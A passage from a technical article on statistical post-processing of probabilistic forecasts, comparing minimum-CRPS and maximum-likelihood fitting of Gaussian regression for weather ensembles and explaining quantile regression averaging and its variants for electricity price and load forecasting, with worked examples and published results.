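3. Search numerically for the coefficients that make this average smallest.
4. Put today's ensemble into the fitted equation to get today's predictive distribution. Tomorrow, move the window forward a day and fit again.

Step 2 is easy because the CRPS of a Gaussian needs no numerical integration. For mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and outcome $y$,

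$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

In the earlier temperature example, NGR turned an ensemble with mean 12.0 and variance 0.64 into a forecast with mean 11.9 and variance 1.768. Suppose the outcome is 14.0 degrees. For the NGR forecast, $\sigma=1.330$ and $z=1.579$, so the bracket is 1.399 + 0.229 − 0.564 = 1.064 and the CRPS is about 1.41 degrees. For a Gaussian with the raw mean and variance, $\sigma=0.8$ and $z=2.5$, so the bracket is 2.469 + 0.035 − 0.564 = 1.940 and the CRPS is about 1.55 degrees. If the outcome is 12.0 instead, NGR scores 0.31 and the narrower raw Gaussian scores better, at 0.19, so the fit has to balance days of both kinds.

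Over $n$ training pairs with a single weight $b$ on the ensemble mean, the function to minimise is

$$\Gamma(a,b,c,d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\left[z_i\bigl(2\Phi(z_i)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z_i)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

$$\sigma_i=\sqrt{c+d\,S_i^2},\qquad z_i=\frac{y_i-a-b\,\bar x_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

No formula gives the minimum, so Gneiting and colleagues searched for it with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm. The algorithm starts from a first guess and moves downhill, using the slopes it has already computed to estimate the curvature of the function. It may stop at a local minimum, so the result can depend on the first guess. Coefficients based on past experience usually make a good first guess.

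### Minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood

The older way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, the method of Jewson and colleagues. It amounts to minimising a different score over the training window, the *log score*, which is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a Gaussian it is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The log score grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only linearly when the error is large. If the outcome in the example changes from 14 to 16 degrees, the CRPS of the raw Gaussian rises from 1.55 to 3.55 and its log score from 3.8 to 13.2.

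This matters most for the fitted width. The slope of each score with respect to $\sigma$ shows how strongly one training case favours a wider or a narrower forecast:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{log score}}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{1-z^2}{\sigma}.$$

When the outcome is exactly at the mean, the slope of the CRPS with respect to the forecast standard deviation is +0.23, so a narrower forecast would score better. For an outlier the slope is negative, but it never falls below −0.56, however far out the outcome lies. One outlier therefore offsets at most two or three outcomes at the mean. Under the log score, an outcome five standard deviations from the mean offsets 24 such outcomes, and one at ten standard deviations offsets 99, so a few bad days or faulty thermometer readings can widen every forecast that a maximum-likelihood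 fit produces.

Both scores are proper, so if the errors follow the assumed distribution, both fits approach the same true coefficients as the training data grow. Maximum likelihood then has a small advantage because its estimates vary less from sample to sample. If the assumed distribution is wrong, no coefficients give the true distribution, and the two fits approach different values. For example, if the true standard deviation is 1 on half of the days and 2 on the other half, but the model allows only one value, maximum likelihood approaches 1.58 and minimum CRPS approaches 1.46.

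*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) gives the general reason. The log score typically penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor, and the CRPS does the reverse. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, halving the standard deviation of the forecast adds 0.81 to the expected log score, and doubling it adds 0.32. Halving it adds 0.046 to the expected CRPS, and doubling it adds 0.092.

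This difference appeared in the University of Washington forecasts. The NGR results given earlier come from minimum CRPS. With maximum likelihood, the 66⅔% intervals for temperature were 5.92 degrees wide instead of 5.43 and contained 72.7% of outcomes instead of 68.6%. The gap was smaller for pressure, where the intervals were 4.92 millibars wide with maximum likelihood and 4.71 with minimum CRPS. Minimum CRPS also had a slightly better log score on the test days, although maximum likelihood minimises that score in training. The CRPS values differed by under 1%, so the gain was almost entirely in narrower intervals. Gneiting and colleagues recommended minimum CRPS, and it became the usual choice in weather post-processing.

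### What a gap between the two fits reveals

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, argued that a gap between the two fits is better taken as a sign that the distribution may be a poor choice than as a reason to prefer one score. They used ECMWF temperature forecasts from 2011 to 2016 for 11 stations in central Europe, at lead times from six hours to four days. For each station and lead time, they fitted a Gaussian, a logistic and a Student-t distribution by both methods. The Student-t has an extra coefficient, the degrees of freedom, which sets how heavy its tails are. When the degrees of freedom are very high, the Student-t is practically a Gaussian.

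At Innsbruck, an Alpine site, the two methods gave clearly different Gaussian forecasts one day ahead, and neither was calibrated. Maximum likelihood gave wider intervals and a PIT histogram with a hump in the middle. Minimum CRPS gave a W-shaped histogram, flatter in the middle but with too many outcomes at both ends. With the Student-t distribution, the two methods gave nearly identical forecasts and nearly flat histograms.

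Across stations and lead times, the Student-t improved the CRPS in 80% of combinations when fitted by minimum CRPS and in 86% when fitted by maximum likelihood. The logistic improved it in 59% and 76%, respectively. On average, the Student-t was only slightly better than the logistic, and at 18 hours ahead its tails were too heavy while the logistic was almost perfectly calibrated.

The true coefficients are unknown in real data, so Gebetsberger and colleagues also simulated 5,000 pairs of forecast and outcome, using coefficients they chose and logistic errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted a logistic model, both maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS recovered the right coefficients on average, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a Gaussian model, both methods got the coefficients of the mean right but not the width, and maximum likelihood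 gave a wider distribution than minimum CRPS. With 50,000 pairs, the two methods no longer differed for the logistic model, but the W shape in the Gaussian model's histogram, which comes from assuming the wrong distribution, became clearer.

In the reverse simulation, with Gaussian errors and a logistic model, the PIT histogram had an M shape. As a quick check, a forecaster can fit a model by both maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS. If the widths differ, a W-shaped histogram suggests that the tails of the assumed distribution are too light, and an M shape that they are too heavy. If no better distribution is available, minimum CRPS is the safer choice. *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), a companion page by the same researchers, describes it as somewhat more robust when the tails are too light.

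### How many past days

In NGR too, a short training window adapts faster and a long one gives steadier coefficients. Gneiting and colleagues tried every length from 19 to 62 days for pressure forecasts. The errors fell sharply up to 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, probably because the weather model's biases change with the season. Windows shorter than 30 days also gave intervals that were too narrow, because a model fitted to so few days overfits and its training errors are smaller than its later errors. They chose 40 days, and many others have used the same length.

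A forecaster with an archive can have recent data and plenty of it by adding the same season from earlier years. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared four ways of adapting NGR to the time of year, for temperature forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead:

- The plain sliding window uses the latest 40 days.
- The regularised sliding window uses the same 40 days, but starts the search from yesterday's coefficients and stops after a single step, so that they cannot jump. Scheuerer proposed this for rainfall.
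- The extended window adds the 81 days centred on the same calendar date in each earlier year, up to four years back.
- The smooth model uses all days of four years in one fit and lets each coefficient follow a smooth yearly cycle.

They fitted each of 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland separately: five on plains, five in the Alpine foreland and five in the mountains. At Innsbruck the coefficients followed a yearly cycle under all the methods, but those from the plain window also fluctuated erratically, in a different way each year. At Hamburg the coefficients from the steadier fits hardly changed with the season, so most of the variation in the plain-window coefficients there was noise.

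The extended window and the smooth model improved the CRPS over the plain window, with a median improvement of about 3% to 5%. The regularised window improved forecasts slightly on the plains and in the foreland but worsened them in the mountains. One step a day was sometimes too slow to keep up with the change of season.

Old training data may be less useful because weather centres keep changing their models. Lang and colleagues tested this with ECMWF's change to a finer grid on 8 March 2016, which altered the model's terrain height and therefore its temperature errors in the mountains. In the two years right after the change, the methods with several years of data lost their advantage at the mountain stations but kept it elsewhere. They regained the advantage at the mountain stations in a later test year, with training data from before and after the change. The smooth model's quality varied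 most after the change because it was fitted only once and could not adapt. This test covered only one model change, and a larger one could favour short windows.

In a supplement, Lang and colleagues repeated the comparison for daily rainfall, using a censored Gaussian and 80-day windows to allow for dry spells. The two multi-year methods again did best.

The plain window was at a disadvantage in this comparison because each station had its own fit, which left 40 forecast-observation pairs to estimate four coefficients, while the extended window had more than 300. Gneiting and colleagues had pooled all their stations, so their 40 days supplied thousands of pairs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against short windows for single stations than against short windows in general.

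### Which stations

*Regional* fitting pools all stations and estimates one set of coefficients. *Local* fitting estimates a separate set for each station from that station's past data. Local fitting usually gives better forecasts because it can correct a valley and a hilltop differently, but it gets only one training pair per day. Hemri and colleagues (2014) found that local fitting of ECMWF forecasts worked best with training windows of 365 to 1,816 days. The Met Office blend was trained on a single month, which is very short by that standard.

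Local fitting is sometimes impossible. Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, had wind forecasts from a 52-member European ensemble for 1,738 stations, but only 161 days of data. The ensemble combined several models and starting times, so its members fell into 12 exchangeable groups. The regression had 15 coefficients, made up of a weight for each group, a constant and two variance coefficients. Regional fitting was stable but only slightly better than the raw ensemble, since one set of coefficients covered stations from North Africa to northern Europe.

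Their solution was *semi-local* fitting, which pools data from similar stations. One version adds data from the most similar stations, as measured by a distance function, to each station's own. The other sorts the stations into clusters and fits one set of coefficients per cluster. Both significantly outperformed regional and local fitting. The clustering version also needs less computation than local fitting, because it fits one model per cluster instead of one per station.

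Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, applied clustering to 8,726 stations worldwide. They described each station by 12 quantiles of its recent wind speeds and 12 quantiles of the ensemble mean's recent errors, and formed new clusters for every forecast date. Stations on different continents can share a cluster if their winds and forecast errors are alike. Of the settings they tried, they chose 90 clusters and a 60-day window, which gives about 5,800 pairs per cluster on average, compared with 60 for a single station. They chose these settings on a period that overlaps most of the final test period, so the reported scores may be slightly optimistic.

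Clustering also helps with rare events. A single station may have no storm in its training window, while a cluster of a hundred stations probably has several. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses clusters for this reason when fitting wind models for extremes. The number of clusters determines where the method falls between the two older ones, since one cluster is equivalent to regional fitting and one cluster per station is equivalent to local fitting.

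### When the search runs away

The numerical search can fail when there is little data. In their comparison of physics-based and AI wind forecasts, Kocsis and Baran fitted the truncated normal model locally with a 60-day training window. Windows of 30 days gave unstable models at lead times beyond ten days. Even with 60 days some fits failed, usually when the training window contained extremely high winds. In those fits the location parameter became hugely negative and the scale very large, which ruined the forecasts.

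This can happen because a truncated normal whose location $\mu$ lies far below zero is almost an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma^2/|\mu|$. A location of −100 with a variance of 500 and a location of −1,000 with a variance of 5,000 therefore give nearly the same forecast, with mean winds of about 4.6 and 5.0 metres per second. An exponential has the heaviest tail that this model can produce, so a few storms in a short window can drive the search towards it. Once there, the CRPS hardly changes however far the coefficients move, so nothing stops them from moving further. The resulting equation is useless, because a change of a few metres per second in the ensemble mean makes almost no difference when the location is −1,000.

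Kocsis and Baran addressed this with a penalty that applies only in such cases. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to more than 50, the loss increases by 0.1% of the sum of their squares. Normal fits stay below the threshold and are unaffected. A constant of −1,000 would add at least 1,000 to the total CRPS of the window. Missing by 16 metres per second every day for 60 days would add less than that.

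### Changing the loss to get sharper forecasts

A penalty can also act on the forecasts themselves, like the one that Baran and Mihalina put on interval width. The loss for their distributional regression networks was

$$\text{loss}=\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+\alpha\,w(F,p),\qquad \alpha=0.006,\quad p=\tfrac{50}{52}.$$

where $w(F,p)$ is the width of the central prediction interval at level $p$. This level is the nominal coverage of the range of a 51-member ensemble, about 96.2%.

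Five networks, which differed in size and in how they divided the data, were trained on temperature forecasts from 2017 for up to five days ahead and tested on those from 2018. Each was run with and without the penalty. The table gives the 2018 results, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Network | Width (degrees) | Coverage (%) | CRPS (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.36 | 69.6 | 1.20 |
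| Small, all data together | 6.98 → 6.11 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 1.02 → 0.99 |
| Larger, all data together | 6.61 → 5.96 | 94.4 → 92.2 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| One per lead time | 6.63 → 6.09 | 94.1 → 92.2 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Refitted daily on 40 days | 7.87 → 7.08 | 96.2 → 94.5 | 1.01 → 1.00 |
| One per station | 6.56 → 6.00 | 93.6 → 91.7 | 0.96 → 0.96 |

Most of the narrowing probably comes from the penalty itself, rather than from the better means that Baran and Mihalina wanted it to produce. For a Gaussian, the 50/52 interval is 4.14 standard deviations wide, so the penalty adds about 0.025σ to the loss. Even if the mean were right, the loss would then be smallest at a standard deviation 8% too small. Coverage would drop from 96.2% to about 94.2%, and the CRPS would worsen by only 0.2%, because it is nearly flat around its minimum. The measured changes are similar, with coverage falling by about two percentage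 points in every network. The root-mean-square error of the mean improved by less than 0.3% in four of the five networks, and by about 3% in the one refitted daily.

The small network's CRPS improvement of almost 3% is harder to explain this way. Its CRPS also improved on the training data, where a network trained on the CRPS alone ought to do at least as well. Training on the CRPS alone must have stopped short of the best fit, and the penalty seems to have helped the optimizer find a better one.

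Four of the five networks already covered less than the nominal 96.2% of outcomes without the penalty, and adding it lowered their coverage further. Only the network refitted daily had the nominal coverage without the penalty, which reduced it to 94.5%.

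## How quantile regression averaging builds a distribution

NGR assumes a shape for the distribution, and electricity prices fit no standard shape well. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, describe short-lived spikes up to a hundred times the usual level and, in some markets, prices below zero. They also cite an analysis of the German market that found several peaks in the price distribution and jumps at round prices. QRA estimates each quantile separately, so it doesn't need to assume a shape.

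### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression estimates the mean of an outcome as a linear function of predictors by minimising squared errors. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the idea to quantiles. They started from the fact that the τ-quantile of a sample is the number that minimises the total pinball loss over that sample. Replacing that number with a linear function of the predictors and minimising the same loss gives an estimate of the quantile for given values of the predictors.

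At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the method becomes median regression, which statisticians already valued because it is less sensitive to outliers than least squares. Koenker later recalled that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought the other quantiles worth modelling before he and Bassett began working on them in the mid-1970s.

If the regression includes an intercept, a share τ of the training outcomes lies below the fit, apart from the few that lie exactly on it. The balancing argument is the same as for a single quantile forecast. With 200 training days and τ = 0.05, about ten outcomes lie below the fit. This holds in the training window even if the predictors are useless, but it isn't guaranteed outside it.

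Taylor and Bunn (1998), in *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression*, used quantile regression to merge several forecasts of the same quantile into one. They showed that dropping the intercept gives up one of the method's main attractions. They also showed that even when each forecast is unbiased, a combination with no intercept and weights that sum to one can still be biased.

### The QRA equation

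Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, which a journal published in 2015, changed the inputs. They entered point forecasts where Taylor and Bunn had entered quantile forecasts. For point forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the QRA forecast of the quantile at level τ is

$$\hat q_\tau=\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}\,x_1+\dots+\beta_{M,\tau}\,x_M .$$

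The coefficients have the subscript τ because each quantile level has its own intercept and weights, which minimise the pinball loss at that level over the training window. A 90% prediction interval requires two regressions, one at 5% and one at 95%. Nowotarski and Weron wrote their formula without a separate intercept, but Weron's 2015 lecture slides, *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, include one, as later papers often do.

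The method needs only past point forecasts from the models. This was a large part of its appeal, because researchers had spent two decades building price models that mostly gave single numbers.

Suppose that two models forecast prices of 50 and 56 euros per megawatt-hour for an hour tomorrow, and that fitting has given these coefficients:

| Level | Intercept | Weight on first | Weight on second | Quantile forecast |
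|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −6 + 25 + 22.4 = 41.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 + 25 + 26.9 = 52.9 |
| 95% | 4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 4 + 30 + 30.8 = 64.8 |

The 90% interval runs from 41.4 to 64.8 euros. This 23.4-euro width is larger than the 6-euro gap between the two forecasts because the coefficients reflect how much past prices differed from past forecasts.

Subtracting the 5% equation from the 95% equation shows what determines the width:

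$$\text{width}=10+0.1\,x_1+0.15\,x_2 .$$

The interval widens as the price level rises, which suits a market where high prices are also more erratic. If both forecasts double, to 100 and 112 euros, the width grows to 36.8 euros.

Disagreement between the forecasts has almost no effect on the width of the interval. With both forecasts at 53 euros the width is 23.25, and with the original two forecasts swapped it is 23.1. In NGR, a larger gap between members widens the distribution whenever $d$ is positive, whichever member is higher. A linear equation in the forecasts cannot do this, because a weight that widens the interval when the first forecast is above the second narrows it when the first is below. A forecaster who believes that uncertainty is greater when the forecasts disagree has to add a measure of disagreement as a predictor.

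### The linear programme and the 99 percentiles

The pinball loss has a kink at zero error, so no formula gives the best coefficients. However, the loss is always the larger of two linear expressions, τ(y − q) and (1 − τ)(q − y), and this makes the problem a *linear programme*, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*, set it out for a related model. For each training case $i$, with outcome $y_i$ and fitted quantile $\hat q_i$, one adds a variable $v_i$ and solves

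$$\min_{\beta,\,v}\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i\ge\tau\,(y_i-\hat q_i),\qquad v_i\ge(1-\tau)\,(\hat q_i-y_i).$$

The constraints keep each $v_i$ from being smaller than the loss. Lowering any $v_i$ that is larger than the loss would reduce the total, so at the solution each $v_i$ equals the loss. With 200 training days and two point forecasts, the programme has 203 variables and 400 constraints, which is very small for such software.

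This is easier than fitting NGR, where the search can stop at a local minimum, because any local minimum of a linear programme is also the global minimum. The solution lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow, where the fitted quantile passes exactly through as many training outcomes as there are coefficients, three in the example.

The other outcomes affect the fit only through which side of it they lie on. If one training price above the fitted 95% quantile had been 1,000 euros instead of 100, every coefficient would stay the same. So one hour with an extreme price cannot distort the fit as it can under maximum likelihood. For the same reason, the 95% quantile does not show how high prices go in the most expensive 5% of hours.

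To get a whole distribution, forecasters repeat the fit at many quantile levels. Serafin, Uniejewski and Weron (2019), in *Averaging Predictive Distributions Across Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, fitted the 99 percentiles from 1% to 99% separately for each hour of the day, or 2,376 regressions for each day's forecast. Forecasters can then interpolate between percentiles. If the 80th percentile is 59.4 euros and the 81st is 60.1, the chance of a price of at most 60 euros is just under 81%.

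The 99 percentiles approximate the middle of the distribution well but don't describe it below the 1st percentile or above the 99th. Even if they are perfectly calibrated, 2% of outcomes, or about one hour every two days, fall outside that range, and the percentiles don't show how far outside. Because each percentile is fitted separately, neighbouring ones can also come out in the wrong order. This is called quantile crossing, and users commonly just sort the percentiles. QRA also cannot reproduce the jumps at round prices, because its quantiles move whenever the point forecasts move and so cannot stay at exactly 50 euros from one day to the next.

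### The founding study

Nowotarski and Weron tested QRA on hourly day-ahead prices from August 2010 to January 2012 for the Jersey Central Power and Light zone of PJM, a large American power market. Their pool held six types of model, each with and without temperature as an input, for 12 in total. Some were plain autoregressions, which predict a price from the same hour's prices on earlier days. Others included autoregressions with two regimes and models with random jumps.

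The 12 models' first forecasts were for 11 February 2011. Nowotarski and Weron built their first intervals for 23 September, so they had 224 days of past forecasts and outcomes to fit the first quantile regressions. The test covered 114 days starting that day, or 2,736 hours.

The four rival methods all built intervals in an older way, by taking a point forecast and adding quantiles of its past errors. They differed in the point forecast, which came from:

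- a standard autoregression with temperature;
- a semiparametric version of it, which an earlier study had found to give the best intervals of the 12 models;
- the simple average of all 12 forecasts;
- a weighted average, with weights from median regression.

The weighted average is closely related to QRA, but it uses one set of weights, fitted at the median, and shifts the result up or down to get the other quantiles, whereas QRA fits separate weights at each level. The table gives the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals and the width of the 90% intervals in dollars per megawatt-hour.

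| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width (90%) | Median width (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 69.7 | 96.1 | 21.28 | 21.34 |
| Best single model | 56.5 | 94.2 | 20.73 | 20.64 |
| Simple average | 58.6 | 94.4 | 25.73 | 23.22 |
| Weighted average | 56.4 | 93.6 | 26.20 | 21.87 |
| QRA | 53.6 | 92.1 | 21.10 | 19.51 |

The intervals from all five methods covered too many outcomes, possibly because prices were calmer in the test period than before it. QRA's coverage came closest to the stated levels. Nowotarski and Weron also applied Christoffersen's test, which checks the coverage and whether the misses come in runs. At the 1% level, it rejected the QRA intervals for only two of the 24 hours.

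Averaging the point forecasts first gave no such gain. The intervals around the simple average were far too wide in the middle of the day, and from hours 11 to 16 the 90% intervals contained every outcome.

QRA improved on the best single model mainly in calibration. Its 90% intervals had a slightly larger mean width but a smaller median width. The evidence is limited because it covers only one zone and less than four months, and the study reports neither the pinball loss nor the CRPS for the five methods.

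Weron summarises a second test, which gave a clearer result. It used prices from Nord Pool, the Nordic market, with six models, only four weeks of data for the quantile regression and 26 weeks of testing. The 90% intervals from QRA contained 89.3% of outcomes and averaged 6.78 euros wide. Those from the semiparametric model, the better of the two single models compared, contained 96.4% and averaged 9.33 euros wide, so QRA was better calibrated and its intervals were 27% narrower.

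Weron also reports a test on electricity demand that compares QRA with the raw spread of the members. The eight members were "sister" forecasts, from regressions of the same form fitted to different periods and with different inputs. Quantiles interpolated directly from the eight forecasts had a pinball loss of 3.19, compared with 3.00 for the best single model combined with its past errors and 2.85 for QRA.

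The gap was much larger on the Winkler score for 90% intervals, which is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which any observation falls outside it. The raw scatter scored 94.3 and QRA 55.9. The sister forecasts were evidently underdispersed.

### The 2014 competition

QRA became widely known through the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. In the official overview, Hong, Pinson and colleagues count 581 participants from 61 countries in four tracks: load (electricity demand), price, wind and solar. Contestants in every track had to submit probabilistic forecasts. In the price track, they submitted 99 quantiles for each of the 24 hours of the next day, and the organisers scored them by pinball loss. The price track had 15 forecast days, according to slides from EDF, the French electricity company whose team won it.

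Team Poland came second. Maciejowska and Nowotarski (2016), in *A hybrid model for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting*, describe its model as an extension of QRA with four blocks: point forecasting, data pre-filtering, quantile regression and post-processing. They added expert judgement, which they thought could matter a great deal when demand is unusually high or low.

Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron credit variants of QRA with the top two places. This description fits Team Poland well but the winners only loosely. *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014* (Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec, 2016) presents three methods that the winners used for prices during the competition, and only one of them combined individual predictors. That method combined 13 predictors, including the same kinds of autoregression as in the Polish pool.

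The same review states that Nowotarski and Weron developed QRA for the competition, but their working paper is dated 31 December 2013, and the price track ran in the last months of 2014. The result is encouraging evidence for the method but hard to interpret, because fifteen days is a short test and nobody can separate the contribution of the quantile regression from those of the filtering and the judgement around it. The competition's lasting effect was to make the 99 percentiles the usual format for price forecasts and the average pinball loss the usual score.

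### Averaging first: the quantile regression machine

With 12 models, QRA estimates 12 weights for every percentile. The *quantile regression machine* (QRM) replaces them with one. The forecaster averages the point forecasts and enters the average $\bar x$ as the only predictor:

$$\hat q_\tau=\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}\,\bar x .$$

Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron (2020) introduced it in *Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with NARX networks* for groups of neural networks. Its name comes from the engineering term for such groups, committee machines. Networks that differ only in their random starting values are exchangeable, so a plain average suits them.

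When QRM uses a simple average, it is the special case of QRA in which all weights are equal. QRA therefore always fits the training window at least as well, and QRM can be more accurate only on new data, where having fewer parameters to estimate can help.

In the example with forecasts of 50 and 56 euros, if QRM keeps QRA's intercepts and puts the sum of QRA's two weights on the average forecast of 53, its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 41.7, 52.9 and 65.0, compared with 41.4, 52.9 and 64.8 from QRA. When the members are this close together, the division of weight between them hardly matters, and estimating it mostly adds noise.

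Serafin and colleagues compared the two methods on Nord Pool and on the Commonwealth Edison zone of PJM, with test periods of 582 and 728 days. Their six point forecasts came from one autoregressive model fitted to the last 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days. Their QRM averaged these forecasts with weights based on each one's accuracy the day before. They fitted both methods with every training window from 14 to 364 days. QRM had the lower pinball loss in both markets at every window length and took almost a third of the time to compute.

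The gap shrank as the windows grew, which suggests that QRA's weakness comes more from a shortage of data than from its design. This is expected, because QRA estimates seven coefficients per quantile and the other method estimates two.

The design also favours QRM because all six members are runs of one model and so are very similar. Three of them, with 714, 721 and 728 days of data, must be almost identical. Separate weights add little in this case, but they can add more when the models differ in kind or quality, or when one is informative about high prices and another about low ones, provided the training window is long enough to show it.

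This pattern is well known among researchers who combine point forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues call it the forecast combination puzzle, because simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory. QRM uses the simple average for the centre and the regression only for the width, which an average cannot supply. Other researchers keep the separate weights but restrict them, either with a penalty on their size or with order restrictions, as in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025).

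### Quantile forecasts as inputs

QRA ignores whatever its models can tell about uncertainty, since only their point forecasts go in. If the models already issue quantile forecasts, the forecaster can go back to Taylor and Bunn's idea and use those. For the 95% quantile, the predictors are then each model's own 95% quantile, $q_{1,\tau},\dots,q_{M,\tau}$:

$$\hat q_\tau=\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}\,q_{1,\tau}+\dots+\beta_{M,\tau}\,q_{M,\tau}.$$

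A simpler method is to average the models' distributions with fixed, usually equal, weights. This can be done by averaging either quantiles or probabilities. For the two Gaussian forecasts from the discussion of blending, with means 10 and 12 and variance 1, averaging the *quantiles* gives a Gaussian with mean 11 and variance 1, and a 90% interval from 9.4 to 12.6. Averaging the *probabilities* gives the wider blend, with variance 2 and a 90% interval from 8.7 to 13.3. Serafin and colleagues note that the quantile average is always the more concentrated of the two. They consider this an advantage in many fields but not for electricity prices, and they average probabilities.

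Neither kind of fixed average accounts for past errors. If two forecasts are both too narrow, their quantile average is also too narrow. Their probability average is wider, but how much wider depends on how far apart the forecasts are, not on past outcomes.

Averaging quantiles with fixed weights can produce a miscalibrated forecast even when the original forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the outcome is $A+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows only $A$ and predicts a Gaussian with mean $A$ and variance 1, and the other does the same with $B$. Both forecasts are calibrated, with 90% quantiles of $A+1.28$ and $B+1.28$. Their equal-weight average is $(A+B)/2+1.28$, and the outcome falls below it 96.5% of the time instead of 90%.

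Taylor and Bunn warned of this bias. A quantile regression with a free intercept would give an intercept of −2.56 and a weight of 1 on each forecast, which recovers the outcome exactly. The weights sum to two because each forecaster has separate information.

#### Constrained weights for electricity demand

Wang, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless constrained the weights to be non-negative and sum to one at each quantile level, with no intercept. They call the method constrained quantile regression averaging. They combined 13 models that forecast quantiles of electricity demand. Five were neural networks, four were random forests (averages over many decision trees) and four were models that add small decision trees one after another. They trained and tuned the models on hourly loads from 2013 and 2014, estimated the combination weights on 2015 and tested on 2016. The data covered New England's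 power system as a whole and each of its eight zones.

Averaged over the nine series, the combination's pinball loss was about 4% lower than the best single model's. Equal weights alone gave a reduction of a little over 2%, so more than half of the gain came from combining the models and the rest from fitting the weights. In the paper's table, the combination has the lowest loss on seven of the nine series, although the paper states that it does on all nine. A variant that uses every quantile of every model is slightly better on the other two.

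At each quantile level, only six to nine of the 13 models had a positive fitted weight, and two had zero weight at every level. The weights also changed abruptly from level to level. For the total load, one of the random forests had a weight of 0.54 at the 30% quantile, 0.26 at 40% and zero at 50%. These jumps, like the unstable weights in the five-member Washington ensemble, are more likely to reflect the similarity of the models than real differences in skill.

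These constraints work only when the inputs are quantiles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried them on something close to ordinary QRA, with one central forecast from each model as input. The pinball loss for the total load rose from 276 without constraints to 357 with them, well above the best single model's 289. An average with non-negative weights that sum to one cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so in the example with two price forecasts, every quantile from 1% to 99% would fall between 50 and 56 euros.

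Constraints helped in a different way for single households, whose demand is far more erratic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used hourly data from ten Irish homes. An unconstrained regression on all quantiles of all models did worse than the best single model in every home, which they attributed to overfitting. The constrained combination of matching quantiles beat the best single model in nine homes, though often by less than 2%.

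#### Different models for different quantiles

Separate weights for each quantile level are useful if some forecasts are good in the centre of the distribution and others in the tails. Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), in *Quantile combination*, found that some leading indicators predict the mean of US economic growth well and others predict the extremes. Weighting the indicators at each quantile by their past scores at that quantile outperformed the usual combination schemes, especially in the tails.

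*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi, 2023) compared the two kinds of input directly. It forecast five-minute prices in South Australia, one of the most volatile electricity markets, for every day from 2018 to 2021. Four models produced quantiles, and a fifth produced only point forecasts. The four were a linear quantile regression and quantile regression forests trained on one month, three months and one year of data. Ordinary QRA used the medians of the four and the point forecast of the fifth. The other version, Q-QRA, replaced the medians with the four models' quantiles at the level being forecast. Both versions were trained on one month of past forecasts. The table gives the average pinball loss at five of the paper's nine quantile levels.

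| Level | Best single model | QRA | Q-QRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.87 | 10.00 | 9.59 |
| 25% | 17.90 | 17.69 | 17.45 |
| 50% | 20.99 | 20.42 | 20.42 |
| 75% | 20.31 | 19.76 | 19.68 |
| 97.5% | 12.67 | 12.86 | 12.48 |

At the median the two combinations are the same by construction. QRA beat the best single model in the middle of the distribution but did worse at both ends, while Q-QRA beat the best single model at every level. In this market the risk of a spike depends on weather, time of day and past prices in ways that a linear function of medians cannot capture. Over the whole distribution the difference between the combinations was small, with a CRPS of 37.17 for QRA and 37.02 for Q-QRA, against 38.14 for the best single model. Most of the gain therefore came from combining models, and quantile inputs mattered mainly to users who care about the tails.

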